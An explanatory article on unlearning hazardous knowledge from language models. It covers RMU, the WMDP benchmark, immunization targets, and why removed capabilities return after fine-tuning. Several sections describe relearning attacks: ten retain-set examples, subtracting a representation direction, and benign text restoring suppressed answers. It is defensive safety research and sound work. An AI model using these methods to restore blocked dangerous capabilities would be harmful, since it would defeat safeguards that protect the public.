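# Reusable features in AI models, the return of removed capabilities, and the cost of making features harder to reuse

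## Reusable features, fine-tuning and unlearning

Machine unlearning means trying to change a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or capability and keeps the rest. A company may want to erase private data because someone has demanded it, or a developer may want to keep a chatbot from helping a user make a weapon. Unlearning is particularly difficult in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because a capability can vanish from a model's answers and then return after a modest amount of further training. This happens in large part because of how these models acquire their abilities.

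A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers that turn numbers into other numbers. Each layer's behavior depends on adjustable values called weights, or parameters. Models have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Pretraining adjusts the weights using a vast amount of general text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it good at summarizing court rulings or answering in a certain tone.

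### What pretraining leaves behind

Each layer encodes text as a long list of numbers, called the text's representation at that layer. A feature is a pattern or direction in a representation that carries some information about the input, such as that the sentence is in French, that a bracket is still open, or that the subject is a virus. Features arise in training without anyone designing them, because they help with prediction, and training on general text favors features that are useful in many contexts. A feature for negation, for example, is useful in both chemistry abstracts and recipes. So a model usually already has much of what it needs for a new task that wasn't part of pretraining. Transferability is how much the features learned on one set of tasks speed up learning another.

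In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) built a toy version small enough to inspect. They trained a small network to continue curves, made 1,000 copies with small random changes to the weights, and looked for copies that continued one particular straight line well. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect, and no good solution lay nearby. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already close to perfect, and the copies all behaved much alike. After pretraining on a mixture of sine waves, lines, sawtooth waves and other shapes, the copies produced many different plausible continuations, some of which fit the test line. The training data had to be varied for so many different skills to lie close to one set of weights.

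Real language models show something similar. Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted how often the noise improved the score on a task. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with model size, from half a billion parameters to 32 billion. Most of these changes improved one task, such as chemistry, while hurting others. Gan and Isola point out that some of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning, so the result is weaker than it first looks. Still, random guessing found improvements in a space of billions of dimensions, where it would be expected to fail.

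### Fine-tuning on the cheap

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the user with a complete new copy of the model for each task. The usual way around this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Their method leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

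$$W' = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and it can be as low as 1 or 2. Training touches only $B$ and $A$. Since $B$ starts out as all zeros, the adapted model begins exactly where the pretrained one left off.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 81 million, roughly one percent of the model, at rank 32.

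Training an adapter this small often works as well as training the full set of weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the adapters covered all the layers. When a dataset was too big for the adapter's capacity, the adapter learned more slowly and full fine-tuning did better. An adapter is enough to redirect what a model can already do, but teaching the model a large body of new material takes more capacity.

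### Intrinsic dimension

Hu and colleagues were inspired by earlier work on why people can tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples, when so many free parameters ought to need far more data. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) answered in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning needs very few free parameters. A task's intrinsic dimension, for a given model, is the smallest number of free parameters with which training can get close to the result of full fine-tuning.

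To measure it, they wrote the model's $D$ weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $z$ is a short list of $d$ numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only $z$. The value $d_{90}$ is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90 percent of the fully fine-tuned score, found by repeating the training with different values of $d$. This threshold is fairly lenient. If full fine-tuning gets 85 percent of answers right, training $z$ only has to get 76.5 percent right.

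Even so, RoBERTa-Large, a language model of the time with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other. Those numbers would fit in less than a kilobyte. The model needed 774 to learn to match duplicate questions, a similar task with about a hundred times as much training data.

Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling throughout pretraining, even though the model wasn't being trained on those tasks. They also compared existing models of many sizes and found that bigger ones tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. This is weaker evidence because the models also differed in their training, and a controlled comparison would have cost too much. The absolute figures are also rough, and the true minimum is probably lower, because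 a random projection is a crude way to search.

The idea has held up on later models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 13 numbers. They trained it on grade-school math problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent, and reached 95 percent with 120 numbers. As in the older work, larger models needed smaller updates.

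The training method mattered a great deal, however. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, 13 numbers brought it to only 83 percent, and they found that this kind of supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. They also note that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems during pretraining, which would make the result less impressive as learning but would help explain how such a small update could work. Thirteen numbers at this precision take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic from scratch, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model before this training brought it out.

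All this helps a hospital or a small company that wants its own version of a model. It helps an attacker equally, meaning anyone who fine-tunes a model to restore or acquire a capability that its developer tried to block, because the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the task is permitted. If the developer suppressed the capability but left the features that supported it, the attacker may need only a little data and a small adapter. These experiments used paraphrases and math problems, so they didn't measure that case directly, and how hard it is to restore a capability depends on how much of it the developer removed.

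### How unlearning works

An unlearning method generally starts from two collections of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make that text less probable instead of more. This does not protect the model's other abilities, so a variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, as Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) explain in their survey of methods in *Forget What Comes Next*.

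Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the representations inside the model instead of on the probabilities that come out. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and Shkabrii and colleagues count it among the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU picks a layer and draws a random direction $u$, which then stays fixed. It fine-tunes a few layers of the model to minimize

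$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2 .$$

In this formula, $h(t)$ is the current representation of token $t$ at the chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is its representation in the original model. The first term moves all the representations of the forget set toward the same meaningless point, at a distance set by $c$. If all hazardous text ends up there, the later layers can't distinguish one hazardous question from another. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the representations of the retain set where they were. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears, it distorts the representations of all the tokens that follow.

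Li and colleagues also built the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public exam on weapon-making would itself be a hazard, so the test serves as a proxy, with questions on precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, or on topics close to it. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since knowing the facts is different from being able to combine them into a working plan.

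RMU did well by this measure. It cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biology questions from around 65 percent to around 30 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from about 58 percent to 57 percent. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make a larger unlearned model answer. The model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, but they tried this with only two questions.

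Fine-tuning is a harsher test of unlearning than prompting. Fine-tuning that brings back a removed capability is called relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the unlearning method RMU is vulnerable to relearning because its changes are largely along the dominant directions of the representations, where further training easily reverses them.

### The dilemma

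A model that knows biology well learns dangerous biology quickly because it already has features for cells, proteins, infection and lab procedure, and the dangerous part is a fairly small addition. A developer could slow that learning by removing the model's underlying knowledge of biology, but medical students and vaccine researchers would then lose a useful tool.

Li and colleagues had this problem with RMU. They grade biological knowledge from school facts about mitochondria, through expert virology such as methods for reconstructing viruses, to recipes for a weapon. They wanted to remove the middle grade, to put the weapon recipes out of reach, while keeping the school facts. The model kept its college biology but lost introductory virology along with the expert kind. The two kinds of virology are entangled because they share features or weights, so a change aimed at one affects the other.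 The choice of retain set, the text used to protect harmless knowledge, caused similar trouble. Harmless biology papers risked teaching the removed material again, and RMU worked better with text quite unlike the forget set, so they settled on Wikipedia articles.

Before RMU, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the broader point in *Self-Destructing Models* that adaptable pretrained models make both harmful and beneficial systems easier to build. The same language model could be adapted into a better tutoring program or into a tool that a government uses to identify dissidents.

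How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who abuse it. It can also let a customer fine-tune the model and then apply unlearning before the model goes into service. Li and colleagues leave fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model for that reason, and they say their work doesn't solve relearning in open models. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune, the developer can't apply unlearning after others have fine-tuned it. Restricting access to the weights can also fail. Henderson and colleagues point to Meta's Llama, whose weights leaked online in 2023 although Meta had meant to share them only with approved users.

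Open-weight models are also no longer far behind closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model could therefore appear within months in a model that anybody can fine-tune, and any safeguard against it has to be in the weights when that model is released.

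## Setting the target: what should become costly and what should stay cheap

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so a developer can at best make harmful fine-tuning difficult. The developer therefore has to say what should become harder, how much harder, and what should stay as easy as it is now.

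Much of this work goes by the name of immunization, which means changing a model before release so that fine-tuning it for a chosen harmful task works badly. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, give the goal in its current form, which has three requirements:

- The model keeps its ordinary performance.
- The blocked task stays hard to fine-tune. How well a safeguard survives fine-tuning and other changes to the weights is its tamper resistance.
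- Permitted tasks stay easy to fine-tune. This is the model's benign adaptability.

A model can keep its ordinary performance and still become harder to adapt to harmless new tasks. For example, it might answer every benchmark question as before but take ten times as long to learn how a hospital writes discharge letters.

### From task blocking to thresholds

Henderson and colleagues called their version of the goal "task blocking." They wanted fine-tuning the model for a harmful task to require so much data or computing power that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while the model stayed useful for desired tasks. They treated the two requirements separately because some attackers lack examples and others lack computing power.

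For data costs, they fix the number of examples $n$ and compare scores:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the released model, $\theta^r$ random weights, $D_n$ the attacker's dataset, $f$ a way of fine-tuning, and $M$ the score on the harmful task. The formula takes the maximum because a competent attacker tries many settings and keeps the best. The result is the head start that pretraining gives the attacker, which is zero or negative in an ideal blocked model.

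For compute costs, they fix the performance level $p$ and compare how much computation it takes to get there:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\theta^{r}, p) - C(\theta, p).$$

$C$ can count training steps, arithmetic operations or hours. Again the ideal is no saving over random weights.

In their own experiment, Henderson and colleagues measured only how much data a model needed to learn the blocked task, which was guessing a person's gender from a short biography. Their method can only remove the advantage that pretraining gives, and on this task there was hardly any. With the pronouns left in, a network with random weights reached over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples, so they had to replace every pronoun with "they" to get a task worth blocking. They also left benign adaptability for later work. They required good predictions on the desired task, but not that other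 people could still fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) added that condition as "trainability", which requires the protected model to learn a harmless dataset in about as many steps as the original. The paper treats it as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune would still be safe from attackers, but warns that without it ordinary users would have a reason to undo the defense. That seems a good reason to require it, because attackers can use any workaround that ordinary users share. The paper also distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of fine-tuning gets the model past a harm threshold, from weak resistance, where getting past it takes at least a certain number of steps. If Casper and colleagues are right, only weak resistance is possible for open-weight models. A further condition, generalization, requires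 the defense to hold against harmful examples the defender never had.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, turned the goal into a constrained optimization problem for image classifiers and image generators. In slightly simplified notation, they look for weights $\theta$ that

$$\text{maximize } \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi,\,x \sim A}\, L\big(\phi(f_\theta), x\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\, \max\{0,\; L(f_\theta, x) - L(f_0, x)\} < \lambda .$$

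$L$ is the loss, a measure of error. $A$ is data from the restricted task, $S$ is data from the original task, $f_0$ is the original model, and $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn from those an attacker might use. The model should do as badly as possible on the restricted task after fine-tuning, a property called non-fine-tunability, while its losses on the original task stay within the tolerance $\lambda$, a property called intactness. Because of the $\max$, getting better on some examples can't make up for getting worse on others. The formula doesn't require benign adaptability, so a model that could learn nothing new would fully satisfy it.

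In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) put all three requirements into one definition, but for a very simple case in which the pretrained features are linear and the attacker trains only a linear layer on top of them. They measure difficulty by the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, because a large ratio tends to make training slow. The pretrained features should make this number much larger for the harmful task than it would be with the raw input. For the permitted task, the features should not increase the number or hurt performance. The paper also shows that if the harmful and permitted data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no set of linear features can make one task hard and the other easy. This is a simple version of the biology dilemma from the previous section.

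The most explicit version for language models comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (a different group from the makers of WMDP). Write $P_F$ for a model's score in the forbidden domain and $P_R$ for its score on everything it should keep. An attack succeeds if the fine-tuned model satisfies, on average over random draws of the attack data,

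$$P_F(\theta_{\text{attacked}}) > \epsilon_f \quad \text{and} \quad P_R(\theta_{\text{attacked}}) > \epsilon_u .$$

The developer's model counts as preemptively unlearned, against a stated class of attacks, if no attack in that class succeeds and

$$P_R(\theta_{\text{released}}) \ge P_R(\theta_{\text{original}}) - \epsilon_r .$$

The developer sets three numbers: the maximum level of forbidden capability anyone may reach ($\epsilon_f$), the minimum general ability that makes a stolen capability worth having ($\epsilon_u$), and the largest acceptable drop in ordinary performance at release ($\epsilon_r$).

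Whether a model withstands an attack can depend heavily on these choices. In one of their experiments, the attacker had 150 training updates to restore hazardous biology knowledge. Among versions that kept at least 90 percent of their general ability, the attacker reached 35 percent on the WMDP biology questions with the protected model and 66 percent with the unprotected one. The protected model withstands this attack if $\epsilon_f$ is 40 percent and fails if it is 30 percent. Neither result covers an attacker who runs 1,500 updates, unless the stated class of attackers includes one.

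The right value for the floor $\epsilon_u$ is also debatable. Li, Wang and colleagues want to exclude attacks that wreck the model, because a wrecked model that scores well may have memorized the attacker's data without reusing anything in the released weights. But an attacker who only wants help with a pathogen may not care whether the model can still do algebra, and a developer worried about such an attacker should set $\epsilon_u$ low.

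This definition also omits benign adaptability. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it separately on three small models. After two passes of harmless fine-tuning, the protected models' loss was within 0.005 of the unprotected models' loss. A developer could add a fourth threshold to the target, limiting how much more training a permitted task may need than it did before protection.

### Recovery and acquisition

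"Hard to fine-tune" covers two goals that people often confuse. One is to stop recovery, where fine-tuning restores access to knowledge still in the weights. The other is to slow acquisition, where the attacker has to teach the model knowledge it never had.

This difference determines what an attacker needs. If a thousand facts are hidden in a model, an attacker who supplies a few hundred of them may be able to recover the rest. If the facts are absent, the attacker has to supply every one that can't be guessed, and so must already have the dangerous material.

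Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts can be recovered. They chose facts from one field, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. After applying unlearning to all of them, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. This training can't teach the model the test facts, so if it now answers those correctly, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. As a check, they ran the same training with made-up birthdays on a model that had never seen them, and it answered at most 31.2 percent correctly, not far above guessing.

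They report a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after this training}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after this training}} .$$

For knowledge from pretraining, every unlearning method tested, including RMU, had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent. However, guessing alone gives a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80 percent on four-way multiple choice, a model that has lost all of that knowledge will still score 25 percent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31 percent.

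A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge remains, but a low one doesn't prove it's gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not reveal the others. Their test also needs separate facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on half the material helps with the rest.

Researchers measure resistance to acquisition by fine-tuning the model on the blocked material itself and counting the steps, tokens or examples it takes to reach a stated level of performance. They call this count the recovery cost, whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. The test can't distinguish these cases, because the training may be revealing old knowledge or teaching it afresh. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many steps would indicate that the knowledge was gone, and that a method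 designed to slow fine-tuning can do well on this test without removing any knowledge. Recovery cost is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know how much fine-tuning an attack would take, because the attacker doesn't care where the knowledge came from.

Li, Wang and colleagues cover both situations. For acquisition they use invented authors whom the model has never read about, and for recovery they use a model that already knows the WMDP material. They also keep the defender's data separate from the attacker's, which shows whether a defense works on material it wasn't built with. Deeb and Roger take a different precaution, separating the attacker's training facts from the test facts to show whether the knowledge was in the model all along.

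### What to compare with

If a model needs 2 million tokens to recover a capability, that figure means little without a comparison. Comparing it with the number of tokens the unmodified model needs to reach the same capability shows how much difference the safeguard makes. But if the unmodified model already has the capability, it needs zero tokens, so the ratio is undefined.

The next candidate is a model trained on the same data without the forget material, often called an oracle. The oracle has nothing to recover, so a protected model that relearns faster must have kept something. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why the models have to be compared on how fast they relearn rather than on their answers. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an oracle on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's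 outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

The oracle also gives a rough boundary between the two goals. If knowledge is removed perfectly, recovering it should take as much training as the oracle needs to learn it, and any training needed beyond that reflects added resistance to acquisition. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this added resistance, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data of a model with about a billion parameters, which then needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model. A second model, which they also trained to be bad at medicine throughout pretraining, needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Filtering is never perfect, so their filtered model only approximates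 an oracle, and for the largest models a true oracle would mean paying for pretraining twice.

Training from scratch sets the upper limit on the resources a defence can force an attacker to use, because the attacker can always train a new model instead. Deng and colleagues count an attack as a partial success if fine-tuning the protected model works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers who have the resources to train from scratch, since no change to the released weights would hinder them.

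For a small classifier, training "from scratch" can mean training random weights on the task data alone. A language model would hardly learn to write that way, so a realistic from-scratch figure includes the compute used in pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the compute needed to recover a capability as a share of pretraining compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, pretraining used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens. The attack used 2.09 million, about 0.01 percent as many.

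### A worked example

In this invented example, fine-tuning the unmodified model to a chosen level on the blocked task takes 1 million tokens. Fine-tuning the protected model to the same level takes 20 million, and training a model from scratch takes 1 billion. A permitted task that takes 2 million tokens with the unmodified model takes 3 million with the protected one.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
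|---|---|---|
| Gain in resistance | 20 ÷ 1 | 20 times |
| Share of the from-scratch cost | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2 percent |
| Cost to legitimate users | 3 ÷ 2 | 1.5 times |

By Henderson and colleagues' compute measure, the attacker's saving over starting from scratch has only fallen from 999 million tokens to 980 million, when the goal was zero. A developer could still truthfully advertise a twentyfold gain, because the attacker now needs 20 million tokens instead of 1 million. Each legitimate user needs fewer extra tokens than an attacker, but there may be many more legitimate users. If a thousand projects each use an extra million tokens, together they use an extra 1,000 million, while each attacker uses an extra 19 million.

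A token count also doesn't distinguish data from compute. Twenty million tokens could be one million tokens of text that the attacker runs through the model twenty times, where the repetition takes only computing time, or twenty million tokens of different text, which somebody has to find or write. Computing time is cheap at this scale. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, but concedes that this isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. It suggests that the main obstacle may be getting good data, which could possibly cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has established how much of that effort an attack needs.

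The recovery cost also depends on the level the attacker wants to reach and on how well the attacker fine-tunes. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate they found for each model, and a less careful search would have made every model look safer. Hossain (2026) finds in *TamperBench* that there is still no standard way to run such tests, and that published defenses are hard to compare because their datasets, measures and attack settings differ.

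A target for the invented model that an outsider could check might have three conditions. First, the model must stay below the chosen level on the blocked task after fine-tuning on up to 50 million tokens from a named collection, with the best settings found in a search of stated size. Second, before any fine-tuning, its score on a named general exam must be within one point of the original model's. Third, each of five named permitted tasks must take at most 1.5 times as many tokens to learn as before. The permitted task in the example just meets its limit, but the safeguard fails the first condition because the attacker reaches the chosen level with 20 million tokens.

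## Diagnosing why a removed capability comes back

Between June and October 2024, three research groups took language models that had supposedly unlearned something and brought it back by fine-tuning them on text that didn't contain the answers. To make a removal last, a developer needs to know what that fine-tuning repaired. Researchers have since offered three explanations, each with some experimental support.

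### Recovery without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported the first results. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and used GPT to write paragraphs of general background, making sure that none answered a test question. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on these paragraphs, they asked them 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. A model that had unlearned by gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before fine-tuning and 6.2 after, close to the original model's score.

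Those grades reflect how relevant and helpful an answer looks, so a fluent wrong answer could get a decent grade. Two other tests by Hu and colleagues are stricter because they look for particular words. In one, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books was trained on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and it began naming Hermione Granger again. In the other, a model recovered the title of an invented author's book after training on text that never mentioned it. Both attacks worked more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. RMU held up better in one respect. The researchers couldn't get the model to complete sentences with the lost material, although its multiple-choice accuracy came back easily.

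*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* brought back removed capabilities with only ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the material to be removed. The paper tried this on RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO, a relative of gradient ascent that treats forget-set answers as ones to avoid), and ordinary refusal training. The original model scored 64.4 percent on the WMDP biology questions.

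| Protection | Before the attack | After ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

A thousand examples fully restored the capability in all three models. The RMU model recovered more than the refusal-trained model, even though refusal training only teaches a model to decline and isn't expected to erase anything.

The same researchers also restored the RMU model without changing its weights. At each layer they found the average direction in which unlearning had shifted the representations of hazardous text, and they subtracted that direction while the model ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7 percent. Since the weights didn't change, this can't have retaught the model thousands of facts. It worked less well on the other two models, which reached about 45 percent (NPO) and 51 percent (refusal training).

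### Why the answers must have been in the weights

A model that recovers removed answers after training on related text may not have retained them, because background reading on influenza, for example, makes some answers about influenza easier to guess. Deeb and Roger ruled out this explanation with the design described in the previous section, in which the attacker trains the model on some of the unlearned facts and the model is tested on others that don't follow from them.

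Their argument starts from a question that general knowledge can't settle, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true date had been 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different. An attacker has those weights and a set of training facts $T$. By the chain rule of information theory, together they reveal

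$$I(T, U(\theta);\,Y) = I(T;\,Y) + I(U(\theta);\,Y \mid T).$$

Deeb and Roger chose facts that make the first term close to zero. If the attacked model still answers well above chance, the information must come from the second term, the weights, and training on $T$ must have undone whatever kept the model from giving the date.

They also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so unlearning did not change the layers that had learned them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent. Retraining on some of these birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83 percent.

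Knowledge from pretraining proved very hard to remove. Deeb and Roger made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25 percent, yet knowledge of the years of historical events still came back after retraining. So the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain why the unlearning failed.

The results differed for facts taught by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for random birthdays stayed high with RMU but fell below 35 percent, not far above guessing, with gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Many unlearning tests use invented facts taught this way, so they may make a method look much safer than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

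### Broken general features

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the return of removed capabilities to unlearning that damages features many facts share. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Harmless text also uses the last two features, so training on it repairs them and makes the model more likely to say "Paris" again.

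Comparing the weight updates that would unlearn two facts shows how much the facts share. In a small Llama model, the updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 84 percent. If the two updates are about the same size, a small step that unlearns Paris weakens Madrid 84 percent as strongly as it weakens Paris. This figure doesn't measure how often the model would get Madrid wrong after unlearning Paris.

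The overlap is so high because of how training computes an update. At a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation $a$ coming into the layer and the gradient $g$ coming back from the output. For two facts,

$$\cos(g a^\top,\, g' a'^\top) = \cos(g, g') \cdot \cos(a, a').$$

Just before the answer, the activations were very similar across facts, and the gradients were fairly similar too. More distant facts, such as what salt contains, overlapped with the Paris update by about 10 percent or less.

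Sondej and Yang then linked this kind of damage to recovery. They unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 50 times with varied settings, and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack on separate facts. For each run, they recorded the accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 percent. The attack restored accuracy to about that level at most, so it could recover only the accuracy lost after that point.

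This pattern is striking, but it is a correlation across runs. Every run began with its gentle phase, so the unlearning that survived was also the earliest. It may have lasted for another reason, such as the easiest facts being removed first. Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest one at which the pattern held. All 50 runs also used variants of their own method, which removes common representations from each update. The pattern would have been hard to test with the standard methods, because they lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point before reaching the same threshold.

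Some of the recovered accuracy may also be guesswork. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 of the cybersecurity questions and found that the attack had raised accuracy on 21. The correct option was the longest in 52 percent of those 21, compared with 14 percent of the other seven. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that part of what came back was skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

They use their threshold to explain why Deeb and Roger found so little lasting removal, saying that those experiments allowed the retain loss to rise by 5 percent. But Deeb and Roger put their 5 percent limit on retain accuracy rather than loss, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable. Low disruption also doesn't guarantee lasting removal. The bilingual model in the previous section matched its English-only oracle almost perfectly and still relearned Korean quickly.

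### Sentence form

If unlearning breaks features that related facts share, then training on text about the same topic should restore the forgotten facts best. This was the usual view until February 2026. The BLUR benchmark, which shares some researchers with *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, seemed to support it, because text close to the forgotten topic restored more than text further away.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained for a fixed number of passes through each collection of text, so larger collections gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every collection for the same number of updates and took the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

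They argue that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. Their main experiment uses TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learned about all 200 and then unlearned ten. The test was to give an author's full name from details such as birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the second contained questions about the full names of different authors.

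The first set contained the missing names, in sentences such as one giving the city where an author was born, but it restored none of them, even after 47 training steps. The second set restored 80 percent of the names after 23 steps and 70 percent after 47. As a check, Yoon and colleagues gave both sets to a model that had never seen the ten authors, and it got every name wrong.

Answers in TOFU tend to open with the same words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowers the probability of every token in an answer, and Yoon and colleagues found that it affected this repeated opening more than the name that follows. When they put the opening into the prompt, the model supplied the right name about 90 percent of the time, so it still had the name but had lost the opening that usually led to it.

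An earlier toy experiment by Hu and colleagues pointed to a similar effect, in which relearning the first part of a familiar sequence can be enough to recover the rest. They trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, and then made it unlearn them. Fine-tuning on lists that stopped at "Anthony" also brought back "Mark", although the new lists never contained it. With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, the model produced it in all 100 test cases after 17 steps. With three repetitions, the model produced it in 23 cases, and with one, in none.

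Yoon and colleagues also changed the forget set by having GPT-4o rewrite its questions in many forms, which makes their evidence stronger than a correlation. After 50 steps of unlearning on this version, name questions about other authors no longer restored anything, and supplying the opening of the answer stopped working as well.

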